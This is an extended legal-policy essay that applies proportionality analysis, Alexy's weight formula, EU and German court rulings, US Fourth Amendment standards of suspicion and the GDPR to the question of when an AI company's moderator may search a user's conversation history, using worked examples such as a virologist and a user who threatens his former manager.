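The test applies primarily to governments, and to companies mainly through statutes. British courts, for example, apply it to the acts of public authorities, as in the sanctions case *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*. An AI company is not a public authority, so the virologist usually couldn't use the test to challenge a search of her account. The test is still worth applying to companies because judges have used it on searches much like a moderator's and have had to explain their decisions.

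### The four steps

A well-known version of the test comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's 1986 decision in *R v Oakes*. Police had caught David Oakes with a small amount of hashish oil. Canadian law required courts to assume that anyone who possessed an illegal drug meant to sell it, unless they proved otherwise. The Court struck this rule down and explained what would justify a limit on a right. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, the goal must be "pressing and substantial", and there must be a causal link between the limit and the goal. Simon Fraser University summarizes the other two requirements: the limit should impair the right as little as possible, and the more harm it does, the more important its goal must be.

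The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). According to a press summary of the judgment, the Treasury restricted Bank Mellat's access to the UK's financial markets in October 2009 because of the Iranian bank's alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality* (2013) explains that most of the judges found the order disproportionate. Lord Reed disagreed about the result, but later courts adopted his wording of the test's four steps.

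Suppose a moderator wants to open the virologist's account history to prevent a biological attack. That aim is clearly legitimate. "Safety" in general is too vague, because almost anything in the account might be relevant to it and the moderator would have nothing definite to measure the search against in the later steps. In the newcomer's case, the aim might be to enforce an earlier ban, which is legitimate but much less important.

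The second step, suitability, is usually easy to pass, since a measure only has to contribute to its aim. Mathen notes in *Rational Connections* (2012) that the Canadian drug law failed even this. The court, as quoted in iiab.live's encyclopedia article *R v Oakes*, called it "irrational to infer that a person had an intent to traffic" from a very small quantity of drugs. A moderator would make the same mistake if it concluded from one question about a virus that the user was planning an attack.

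Opening the history is easier to defend because the moderator is still looking for evidence, but the search is suitable only for some kinds. It can reveal the rest of a project that someone has split into small tasks, but it often won't show what the project is for.

### Would something milder do?

The third step, necessity, decides most of the moderator's cases. In Lord Reed's version, a court considers whether a less intrusive measure could have been used "without unacceptably compromising" the aim. The Treasury's order failed partly because it didn't meet this test. Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* quotes the majority's reasoning that any bank doing international business might unknowingly serve firms involved in Iran's weapons programmes. The Treasury managed that risk at comparable banks by requiring them to observe financial sanctions and warnings, and it couldn't justify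 treating Bank Mellat so much more harshly.

An AI company could fail in the same way. Suppose 50 biologists ask for similar help, and the moderator gives 49 of them a partial answer without searching their histories. It searches the history of the 50th, the virologist, because her institute has a military name. The company then has to explain why a partial answer is safe enough for the others but not for her. The institute's name may be a reason, but Anthropic's sweep of such institutions found mostly ordinary civilian science.

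A moderator can also refuse to help, an option the police usually lack. If its only aim is to avoid helping an attacker, refusing works at least as well as any search and requires no reading of old conversations, so a search to decide whether to help would never be necessary. That conclusion seems too strict, since a refusal could lose the virologist her grant and deprive other people of a vaccine. The company can reply that it also aims to help legitimate researchers, which it can't do by refusing everyone.

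So the result depends on the aim the company states, and the company must actually have that aim. A company that searches the virologist's history but would refuse her whatever it found is not trying to help legitimate researchers. It should refuse her without searching. The cost calculation also ruled out searches that can't change the moderator's response, but here the reason is her right to privacy, so it applies even if the search costs the company nothing.

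Asking the virologist about the project intrudes much less than reading a year of her conversations. But attackers lie, so a question can replace a search only if the moderator can check the answer, for example by having the institute confirm that it runs the project. Even an unchecked answer may help by narrowing a later search to one project. Because a refusal and a search would both burden the virologist, the moderator could let her choose between them. Some scientists would rather show their earlier work than lose the help, while others would take their question elsewhere.

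Refusing to help the man who typed that he would kill his former manager may leave the manager in just as much danger, because the man may not need an AI model's help. Asking him whether he means it is milder than a search, but it may warn him, or he may lie. The moderator should still read the rest of the conversation first, which may show that he is writing a thriller. If it doesn't, opening his recent history is much easier to justify than in the virologist's case, because no milder measure would protect the manager as well.

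Judges may uphold a government's measure even if a milder one is imaginable. The Canadian court relaxed its wording within months of *Oakes*, according to Simon Fraser University, and allowed a reasonable margin instead of a "precise line". This makes sense when a legislature has to write one rule for millions of people. A moderator looking at one account has less justification for such a margin, since it can try a question or a partial answer first and search only if that fails.

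### Putting numbers on the balance

A search can pass the first three steps and still do more harm than good. Under Lord Reed's fourth step, a court weighs the effect on people's rights against the importance of the aim, but only "to the extent that the measure will contribute to its achievement". A company can therefore count only what the search is likely to add to preventing a pandemic, not the whole value of preventing one.

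In *On Balancing and Subsumption*, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003) tries to make this weighing more orderly. He starts from a rule he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. He grades both the harm and the importance as light, moderate or serious. He says the German Constitutional Court reasoned this way about health warnings on cigarettes. Printing a warning is a light burden on tobacco firms and the dangers of smoking are serious, so the court found the warnings obviously justified.

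Alexy's weight formula turns the grades into numbers. For each side, it multiplies three things:

- intensity, meaning how much is at stake for that side in this case
- abstract weight, meaning how important the principle is in general
- reliability, meaning how well the evidence supports the claims about what is at stake

It then divides one product by the other:

(safety's intensity × abstract weight × reliability) / (privacy's intensity × abstract weight × reliability)

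Light, moderate and serious count as 1, 2 and 4. Reliability is 1 for a certain claim, 1/2 for a plausible one, and 1/4 for one that is merely not evidently false. A result above 1 favours the search.

Suppose the moderator wants to read a year of the virologist's conversations on a weak suspicion. An attack would be a serious harm (4), and the protection of life has a high abstract weight (4), but the evidence is weak (1/4). Reading the conversations is a serious intrusion (4) on a right of moderate weight (2), and the intrusion is certain (1). Multiplying the scores on each side gives 4 for the search and 8 against it, a ratio of 0.5, so the search fails. The first three rows of the table vary the evidence, and the last two keep it weak but make the measure milder.

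| Measure | Evidence of danger | Safety | Privacy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a year of conversations | Weak | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 0.5 |
| Read a year of conversations | Plausible | 4 × 4 × 1/2 = 8 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 1 |
| Read a year of conversations | Certain | 4 × 4 × 1 = 16 | 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 | 2 |
| Read only this week's conversations | Weak | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 1 |
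| Ask about the project | Weak | 4 × 4 × 1/4 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |

A moderator can therefore justify a measure either by finding better evidence or by intruding less. The last two rows are somewhat too favorable to the milder measures, because their scores are based on the assumption that these measures protect the public as well as the full search would. If asking a question would protect the public much less, its safety score should be lower.

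When the two sides tie, Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature. A company has no democratic mandate, so a tie is a weaker reason for it to go ahead.

### How much do the numbers mean?

Critics doubted balancing long before anyone attached numbers to it. As Alexy reports, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought there were no rational standards for weighing rights, so judges do it "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink thought balancing ultimately depended on subjective decisions. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes a related worry that rights lose their force if judges can always weigh them against something else.

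On this view, the formula makes matters worse by making a guess look like a measurement. The tie in the second row, for example, depends on counting the grades as 1, 2 and 4. If they counted as 1, 2 and 3, safety would score 4.5 and privacy 6, so the search would fail at 0.75 even though nothing about it or the virologist had changed. The article *Una vez más* criticizes the formula for a different reason. It accepts Alexy's laws of balancing but argues that they only limit a decision-maker's discretion, so a formula that uses them to rank the two sides misrepresents them.

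Alexy replies that the judgements behind the grades need reasons, which other people can examine. His main example is a case about the German magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. It found that the first insult did only moderate or light harm, since the magazine had given many people joke descriptions of this kind, so damages for it were disproportionate. It found that the second insult humiliated him for his disability, a harm serious enough to justify damages. The court gave reasons for both grades, though people may still disagree with them.

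Alexy also says that judgements, not arithmetic, remain the basis of the argument, and he warns against using too many grades. This supports using the formula as a checklist, but gives little reason to treat 0.9 and 1.1 as different answers. A company that used the formula would have to write down how strong its evidence was, and a reviewer could challenge that entry.

The three grades also work poorly in extreme cases. In the earlier example of a million users, a user flagged by the request screen has a 0.18% chance of being dangerous. The lowest reliability in the formula is 1/4, about 140 times as high. If the moderator entered 0.0018 instead, the result for a year of conversations would fall from 0.5 to 0.0036. But the formula also caps the harm of a pandemic at 4, although a pandemic is far more than four times as bad as a light harm. Correcting only one of these values would give a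 badly biased answer. For rare catastrophes, the earlier calculation of expected harm is a better guide, though it requires estimates that nobody can make with confidence.

### What the EU's top court requires of automated searches

Governments have used software to search many innocent people's records for signs of terrorism, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has applied the proportionality test to these searches several times. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it considered laws that made phone and internet companies keep or analyse data on their customers' communications, such as whom they contacted and from where. The court's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that a government can't require companies to keep everyone's data just to fight crime in general. The court made an exception for a serious threat to national security.

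It allowed automated analysis of everyone's data under the same exception. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body must be able to review the decision. Collecting one person's data in real time requires a valid reason to suspect that person of involvement in terrorism. A general fear of terrorism is therefore not enough to track a particular customer in real time. Similarly, a general fear of bioweapons would be a poor reason to open a particular biologist's history.

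Two years later, in *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) examined a screening system with two stages, like those of many AI companies. Airlines send police units the booking details of everyone who flies into or out of the EU. Software compares the bookings with databases and a set of criteria, and staff then check each match. The court held that giving the authorities such data interferes with people's rights, and so needs a justification, even if the data aren't sensitive and nobody suffers any inconvenience.

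In 2018 and 2019, staff found that at least five out of six people the software identified were false matches. The court decided that this did not make the system unsuitable, because the software had also identified some passengers who presented a real risk. But the court said that suitability depended on staff checking the matches properly. An AI company could use the same argument to defend a screen with many false positives, provided the screen finds some dangerous users and reviewers reliably catch its mistakes. In the example of a million users, though, more than 99 in 100 flags were wrong, so the reviewers would have a much harder job.

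The court upheld the system only by interpreting the law strictly. Police units may compare bookings with lists of wanted people or objects, but may not search other databases for whatever they can find. The criteria must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt, and the units must review them regularly to reduce false matches. If the authorities want to consult a passenger's data again later, they need new grounds and, normally, approval from a court or independent body that isn't part of the investigation. At an AI company, by contrast, the staff who want to read a user's history may work for the same team that decides whether they can.

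### Can a language model do the screening?

The EU court also ruled out self-learning systems for assessing passengers before they travel, because the law requires "pre-determined" criteria. The court said this excludes machine learning that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It added that people may be unable to find out why such a program produced a match. In that case, staff can't check the match properly and the passenger can't challenge it in court.

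It is unclear how this would apply to a language model. Most models don't change while in use, so a moderator built on one may not be self-learning in the court's first sense. The point about unexplained matches applies much more directly, because the explanation a model writes for flagging the virologist may be plausible without describing what caused the flag.

A company could partly meet the court's concern by giving the model written criteria and having it flag the messages that meet each one. A reviewer could then check those messages without relying on the model's explanation. An instruction to "decide whether this user is dangerous" would leave the model to choose its own criteria, which is much harder to reconcile with the ruling. The company wouldn't need to publish every detail. The court accepted that authorities might not tell a passenger the exact criteria while the case is with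 them, as long as the passenger can understand how the system works well enough to decide whether to go to court.

### Germany's sliding scale

In 2023 the German Constitutional Court ruled on software that comes closer to an investigation of someone's account history. Police in the state of Hesse used a program from the US company Palantir to connect their databases and look for links between people, places and events. They used it in about 14,000 cases a year, about 12,000 of them to prevent crimes before any specific danger had appeared. Hamburg had passed a law allowing similar analysis but had not yet used it.

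The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) dealt with the first three steps in a few sentences. Preventing serious crime was a legitimate aim, the software helped achieve it, and the police had no equally effective alternative that intruded less. Necessity was easy to satisfy because the police, unlike an AI company, could not refuse a request. The laws failed at the fourth step because they let the police analyse almost any data by almost any method without requiring strong enough grounds.

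The court required stronger grounds for more intrusive analysis. A serious intrusion is allowed only to protect something especially important, such as someone's life, and only if there is an identifiable danger. For a less serious intrusion, one of those conditions can be enough. If the software finds only what officers could realistically have found by hand, though more slowly, it may be enough that they use the data for a purpose the law already allows. They may not search people's data without any grounds.

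How intrusive an analysis is depends partly on the amount and type of data it uses, and the court mentioned that leaving out social networks would make it less intrusive. An open-ended search for unusual patterns is more intrusive than a search for one known fact. The court considered it particularly serious for a machine to rate how dangerous an individual is. A check that takes seconds and has no consequences for people who don't match is relatively mild, even if it covers a great many people.

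On this scale, software that reads every request once and keeps no record of the harmless ones would rank low. A model that reads a user's full history and labels the user malicious would rank high, even though it never searches outside the service.

The court also said that, to establish an identifiable danger, the police need specific facts indicating what sort of incident may happen, that it may happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved. They can't rely on general experience that people of a certain kind sometimes commit crimes. The second user's message names a victim and a day, so it comes close to meeting this standard if he might mean it. The virologist's request and her employer's name do not meet it. A careful bioweapons developer would probably not reveal enough to meet it either, which is a drawback of the rule. With less evidence, the moderator could still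 use milder checks, such as asking about the project.

The court said that legislation must explicitly exclude self-learning systems from analysis done before any identifiable danger exists. It allowed the police to use them in other situations, but only with special safeguards. It struck down the Hamburg provision and let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023 under strict conditions. In each case, officers had to explain in writing what grounds they had and why the data they wanted would help.

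### When the searcher is a company

The European airline case shows how such rules apply to private firms. The court held that the airlines' legal duty to pass on booking data doesn't make them public authorities. They have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy statute, when they collect the data and send it to the police. Separate rules cover what the police then do with it.

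An AI company that searches its users' accounts on its own initiative is also a private firm, and lacks some of the features that persuaded judges to allow government searches. The EU court required clear and precise rules on when the authorities may use people's data. OpenAI, as described earlier, sets no public limit on how far back its reviewers may read. If the court's standard applied to OpenAI, a user could argue that even a sensible search failed it.

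Many searches by companies are less serious than similar ones by the police, because the police can arrest people, whereas a company can only close an account, and the user can often go to a competitor. This argument is weaker when the company may report what it finds, because the user then faces the police anyway.

Governments can't avoid the test by having companies do the searching for them. The laws in *La Quadrature du Net* placed duties on private phone and internet providers, and the court still reviewed those laws for proportionality. If an EU government ordered AI companies to examine every user's history for signs of terrorism, it would have to justify the order in the same way.

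## How much suspicion must come before a search?

American courts judge a search mainly by how much reason the police had to suspect someone beforehand. They rarely apply the four steps that European and Canadian courts use. The American rules come from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and normally binds only the government. An AI company can still learn from them, because American judges have spent decades deciding what counts as a good enough reason to search.

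### From no suspicion to probable cause

Police need no suspicion to look at what anyone can see, such as a car parked in the street or a public web page. To stop someone briefly, they need reasonable suspicion, a standard that goes back to *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). In that case, a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop and looking in its window, about a dozen times in all. He also saw them talk to a third man. He suspected a robbery, stopped all three, patted down their clothes and found guns on two. The Supreme Court upheld the search. As the National Constitution Center summarizes the ruling, police may stop a person they reasonably suspect of a crime, and frisk that person if they reasonably believe he is armed.

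Each thing the men did was innocent on its own, so police can base suspicion on a combination of harmless facts. But the detective had to be able to state those facts, since a hunch isn't enough, and he could pat the men down only for weapons. A moderator that followed the same rule could read the messages around an alarming request for signs of an attack, but the request wouldn't justify reading the whole account.

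A full search normally requires probable cause. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), police had an anonymous letter accusing a married couple of bringing drugs from Florida. It predicted that the wife would drive their car south and the husband would fly down to drive it back. Police confirmed that he flew to Florida and set off north in the car the next morning. The Court held that the letter alone would not have justified a warrant, but that the letter and the police confirmation together did, because a judge needs only a "fair probability" that a search will find evidence of a crime.

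The police confirmed travel plans that a stranger could not easily have known. If someone accused the virologist of building a weapon, a moderator would learn much less by confirming that she works where the accuser said, because anyone can find that on her staff page.

### What the standards mean in numbers

In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Police near Baltimore had stopped a car for speeding in 1999 and found cash and cocaine. None of the three men inside would say whose they were, so the police arrested all three. The Court unanimously upheld the arrest of one passenger.

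If the cocaine belonged to only one of the men and nothing pointed to any of them in particular, the chance that it was Pringle's was one in three. The Court thought the men might well have been acting together, which would make the chance higher, so the case doesn't set the threshold at a third. But it suggests that probable cause can be less than "more likely than not".

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports a survey that asked 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, to put a number on the certainty each legal standard requires. It compares their answers with those from C.M.A. McCauliff's survey of federal judges, published in 1982. The table gives the judges' average answer for each standard.

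| Standard | McCauliff's survey | *Legal Standards By The Numbers* |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | about 30% | 42% |
| Probable cause | about 45% | 50% |
| Preponderance of the evidence (most civil trials) | about 55% | 54% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt (criminal trials) | about 90% | 90% |

Judges' answers varied widely around these averages. In McCauliff's survey, answers for probable cause ran from 10% to 90%, and one judge left reasonable suspicion blank because he had never heard of it. The later survey also found wide variation on both standards, so one judge could allow a search that another would reject on the same facts.

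A typical flag from an AI moderator may fall far below all these figures. In the example of a million users, only 0.18% of the people flagged by the request screen were dangerous, and investigating them raised that share only to 3.1%. A little over a third of the school alerts in Kansas concerned something real, which is close to what judges mean by reasonable suspicion, but those alerts covered problems much more common than planned attacks.

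Courts don't always check how often a method is right, though. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a police dog named Aldo twice signalled drugs in the same man's truck. Neither search found a drug that Aldo had been trained to detect, although the first turned up methamphetamine ingredients. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a dog's certification or recent training can normally establish that its signal is reliable. The police didn't have to produce records of Aldo's mistakes in the field.

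Aldo's handler practised with drugs hidden in six to eight of every ten vehicles. Suppose a dog detects 90% of hidden drugs and wrongly signals at 5% of clean cars. Its signals are correct 98% of the time if seven cars in ten contain drugs, but only 15% of the time if one car in a hundred does. Critics of drug dogs pointed to New South Wales in Australia, where police found drugs in about 20% of the searches that followed a dog's signal in the first nine months of 2011.

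An AI company would repeat this mistake if it justified searching people's accounts with results from a test set full of dangerous requests. It would have less excuse than the police, since it can easily record how often its reviewers dismiss a flag.

### Suspicion of a particular person

Police also need evidence about the person they search, not just about the people nearby. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), officers had a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender for heroin. They also searched the customers and found heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. The Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because being in the same bar as a suspected dealer is not probable cause.

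In *Pringle*, the Court distinguished passengers in a car containing cocaine from customers in a public tavern. It reasoned that people travelling in a small car are often engaged in something together, whereas tavern customers may be strangers. A moderator could judge links between accounts in the same way. Two users who appear at the same exit point of a commercial VPN may be strangers, like the tavern customers. The newcomer's payment card suggests a closer link, as the car did, because people rarely share a card with strangers.

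Even so, the card only gives the moderator a reason to check whether the newcomer is the banned user, not to read her conversations. The military name of the virologist's institute is even weaker grounds for suspicion, because it applies to everyone who works there.

### Searches without suspicion

The Supreme Court allows some searches of people whom nobody suspects. In *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), it let police stop every driver at a checkpoint and look briefly for signs of drunkenness. At the only checkpoint they had run, police arrested two drunk drivers from 126 vehicles (1.6%).

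Indianapolis police then set up checkpoints to find drugs. They stopped 1,161 vehicles and arrested 104 people (about 9%), roughly half of them for drug offences. Despite this much higher success rate, the Court struck the programme down in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) because its main purpose was to catch ordinary criminals, whereas sobriety checkpoints dealt with an immediate danger on the road. The Court added that police could almost certainly use a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack.

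Courts allow other searches for "special needs" beyond ordinary policing, such as drug tests for train crews after serious accidents, but the purpose matters here too. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital had tested some pregnant patients for cocaine and given positive results to the police. The hospital wanted to get the women into treatment, but it used the threat of prosecution to do that. The Court held that the special-needs exception didn't cover such tests without the patients' consent.

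Request-only screening is as brief and general as a sobriety checkpoint, and it too deals with an immediate danger, since the service could do harm by answering. The comparison holds as long as the result only affects whether the model helps. If a company scanned requests mainly to find suspects for the police, the scanning would be closer to the Indianapolis checkpoints or the Charleston hospital's drug tests.

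Reading every user's account history is far more intrusive, so the comparison doesn't extend to it. In *Sitz*, the Court noted that holding a particular driver for longer tests might require suspicion of that driver. A moderator could likewise screen every request but open a user's history only for a reason specific to that user.

### When harmless facts add up

For a long time, American law gave people little protection for records held by companies. Under the third-party doctrine, a person who voluntarily hands information to someone else can't expect it to stay private from the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) traces the doctrine to a 1976 case about a customer's bank records. Read broadly, it would leave everything a user types into ChatGPT unprotected by the Fourth Amendment.

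The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant. A single record shows little more than which mast a phone connected to, but the Court held that together the records gave "an intimate window into a person's life". Obtaining them was therefore a search, which normally requires a warrant.

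Lawyers call this argument the mosaic theory. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), a federal appeals court noted that an observer learns little from a woman's visit to a gynaecologist, but much more if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later. Conversations with an AI model add up in the same way. Someone who asks about morning sickness in March and tenancy law in April reveals more than either question would alone.

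The main difficulty with the mosaic theory is that nobody can say how many facts make a mosaic. An officer who asks for one day of records needs to know beforehand whether the Fourth Amendment applies. *Carpenter* held that accessing seven days of records was a search, but did not decide whether a shorter period would be.

In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court removed much of this uncertainty for location data. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones in a certain area at a certain time. Google first supplied anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres during the half-hour before and after the robbery. It then gave the police two hours of movements for a shorter list of phones, and finally the names of three users,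 including Okello Chatrie.

The government argued that obtaining such a short stretch of data did not count as a search. The Court disagreed, six to three, because even a brief record can reveal a person's politics, faith or relationships, and the police could choose any hours they wanted from a database that covered everything. It also rejected the argument that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google record his location. Justice Alito, dissenting, thought Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

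The Court held that the police had conducted a search but did not decide whether it was lawful. It left lower courts to decide whether the warrant rested on probable cause and was specific enough, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains.

By the same reasoning, a moderator can't excuse a search of the virologist's account by saying it read only a week of her messages. Reading a week of messages is less intrusive than reading a year of them, so it needs less justification, but the moderator still chose that week from a nearly complete log of what she had asked.

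### Police requests for chat logs

When the Congressional Research Service reviewed the law in May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided whether users can expect their chatbot histories to stay private from the government. *Chatrie*, decided the next month, doesn't mention AI. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) argues that the decision weakens the claim that users give up their privacy by typing into a company's system. The Court compared location histories to emails and documents that people store with Google but regard as their own, and a chat log fits that description even better than a location history does.

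Suarez and Mieczkowski also warn lawyers not to rely on *Chatrie* alone, because it concerns location. For message content, they cite *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which an appeals court required a warrant for emails held by a provider. EFF, a digital rights group, had argued before *Chatrie* that the Fourth Amendment already protects AI prompts. The argument is strong, but it remains a prediction about how courts will rule.

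In practice, investigators have been getting warrants. The first known federal warrant to OpenAI for user data came in 2025, in an investigation of child abuse websites. The suspect, known only by a username, had told an undercover agent that he asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant identified his account by that prompt and two of ChatGPT's replies.

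The ChatGPT warrant authorized a reverse search, which starts from a piece of information and looks for the person behind it. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers it properly limited because the prompt and the long replies were so distinctive that a false match was very unlikely. She contrasts it with a demand for everyone who searched for a particular address, which could identify party guests and a pizza courier as well as an arsonist. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was a "general warrant", an open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment forbids.

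An AI moderator does reverse searches all the time, meaning that it looks for people who match a clue instead of starting with a suspect. For example, a classifier that scans every conversation for talk of toxins produces a list of people who mentioned them, most of whom are innocent. The police would need a judge's approval to make a company produce such a list, but the company can make one for itself without asking a judge.

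### Why the Fourth Amendment rarely binds a company

The Supreme Court explained the rule for private searches in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. An agent took the bags out again and tested the powder, which was cocaine. The Court held that the employees hadn't violated the Fourth Amendment, because it doesn't apply to private people acting on their own. It also held that the agent didn't need a warrant to look at what the employees had already seen.

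The Fourth Amendment therefore doesn't prevent OpenAI or Anthropic from reading the virologist's whole account without suspicion, but privacy statutes may still restrict them.

Different rules apply if a private party acts for the government. Courts consider whether officials encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the searcher wanted to help the police or had its own purposes. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL had stopped an email because its software matched one of four attached images to known child abuse material. AOL forwarded the email to the national clearing house for such reports, where an analyst opened it and looked at all four images. The appeals court held that the clearing house was a government body, or at least acted for the government, largely because Congress had given it special law enforcement duties. The analyst had also gone further than AOL, whose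 software had identified only one image.

An AI company has no comparable duties, and ordinary cooperation with the police probably wouldn't make it part of the government. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo and Facebook had investigated a user involved in child exploitation. Both companies had dealings with law enforcement, but another appeals court found that they had searched for their own business reasons. A user's case would be much stronger if police asked an AI company to search an account for them, or if a law required the company to search every account.

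### Files that only software has examined

Appeals courts disagree about what police may do when a company's software has flagged a file but no employee has opened it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had flagged four email attachments as matches for known child abuse images, and the police opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the police had gone beyond Google's search because no Google employee had looked at the images in that email. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled similarly in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

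The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have sided with the police in similar cases. In their view, a software match makes it almost certain what an image shows, so an officer who opens it learns nothing significant beyond what the match already showed.

This reasoning is much less convincing for conversations, because a language model's judgement that a conversation is dangerous is often wrong. An officer who opens the conversation will learn a great deal that the label didn't contain. Even the Fifth and Sixth Circuits might therefore require a warrant if only a classifier had examined the conversation.

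*Jacobsen* suggests that if an employee has read the conversation, the Fourth Amendment would let police read the same messages without a warrant, though separate statutes govern what companies may disclose. So the more of an account a company's reviewers read, the more of it police may be able to read without a warrant. A reviewer who reads a year of the virologist's conversations could weaken her protection for that whole year, even if only one message caused concern.

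### Should companies adopt the standards anyway?

OpenAI already holds law enforcement to one of these standards. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) quotes the company's policy of giving user content to law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". Pfefferkorn supports the policy because companies can set expectations before the courts do. Under it, a detective needs probable cause to read the virologist's conversations, but OpenAI has published no threshold for its own reviewers.

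An AI company could adapt the sliding scale of suspicion in American standards for police searches. *Cybersurveillance Without Restraint* (2013) describes the American Bar Association's standards for police access to records held by third parties. Their scale runs from probable cause through reasonable suspicion down to relevance. The company might require only relevance before a reviewer reads the conversation around a flagged request, and reasonable suspicion before anyone opens the account's history.

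One reply is that a company should need much less suspicion than the police if it only refuses requests, because a refusal is far milder than an arrest. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* notes that the law requires more certainty when a mistake would do more harm, and in *Probable Cause Pluralism*, the legal scholar Andrew Crespo argues for adjusting even probable cause to its context.

That is a good reason not to demand probable cause before a refusal, but it doesn't settle how much suspicion a search should require. The brief stop in *Terry* was also much milder than an arrest, and the police still needed specific facts to justify it. Reading a year of someone's conversations intrudes on them even if the worst outcome is a refusal. And a referral to the police could still lead to an arrest.

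However, the judges' percentages are a poor fit for rare catastrophes. If a moderator had to be 30% sure that a user was dangerous before searching, it could not open the history of any of the flagged users in the example of a million users. It would have to refuse them all or help them all, even though a search would clear most of the innocent ones. A moderator's search may also benefit the person searched, which a police search seldom does, because it may get the virologist the help she asked for.

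Companies would therefore do better to borrow the demand for specific facts than the percentages. Before opening an account's history, a reviewer would have to state what this user did that an innocent person in the same position probably wouldn't have. The reviewer could easily do this for the man who named a victim and a day, but not for the virologist, because an honest virologist would have sent the same request. The moderator should therefore ask her about the project first.

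The percentages are more useful for bans and reports to the police. In the example, 97% of the people still under suspicion after an investigation were innocent. No judge in either survey would be likely to accept an arrest on those odds, and a company shouldn't report anyone to the police on the same odds.

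## What does privacy law let a company search?

Privacy statutes apply directly to companies, so they limit an AI moderator much more than the Fourth Amendment does. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything a company can do with information about an identifiable person, including having software read it. It also applies to foreign companies that offer services in the EU. A company has to justify each of the five levels of search under the GDPR, though none is forbidden outright. Wider searches are harder to justify.

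### The request and the conversation

A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. To answer the virologist's question, it can rely on its contract with her, because it can't answer without processing what she typed. Screening the question for danger fits less easily under the contract, since the EU's Court of Justice accepts that ground only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. The more natural ground is "legitimate interests", which has a three-part test:

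- The company, or someone else, has a legitimate interest in using the data.
- Using the data is necessary for that interest, so nothing less intrusive would work as well.
- The person's own interests and rights don't outweigh it.

This resembles the proportionality test that courts apply to governments, except that the company applies it first, to its own conduct, and a regulator may never check the result. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest, and preventing a model from helping a poisoner would almost certainly qualify too. The third part depends partly on what people reasonably expect. Most users would probably expect software to check a request and the messages around it, especially if the company has told them it does, so Levels 1 and 2 are the easiest to defend.

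### The account's history

Under the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation, a company must specify why it is collecting data and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose. A chatbot company stores the virologist's old conversations so that she can reopen them. Reading them to judge whether she is dangerous is a different purpose, so the company should have named it from the start. If it didn't, it must show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, taking into account the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for her.

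Long retention makes this rule more important. The Stack reported that under terms Anthropic announced in August 2025, the company trains on consumers' data unless they opt out and keeps the data for five years. Keeping a conversation for training doesn't give a company permission to search it for signs of bad character.

A separate rule, data minimisation, limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court of Justice held that Meta could not use all the personal data it had for advertising without limits on time or type. Preventing an attack is a much better reason to use data than selling advertisements, but minimisation applies to every purpose. If a moderator were investigating a user's question about a virus, the company would struggle to justify searching that user's conversations from last year about a divorce.

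The largest obstacle at this level may be the special rules for sensitive data, which includes information about health, politics, religion, ethnicity and sex life. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and a substantial public interest set out in law, but not legitimate interests. The Court of Justice has interpreted "sensitive" broadly. In 2022 it held that the name of a Lithuanian official's spouse or partner could count, because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it.

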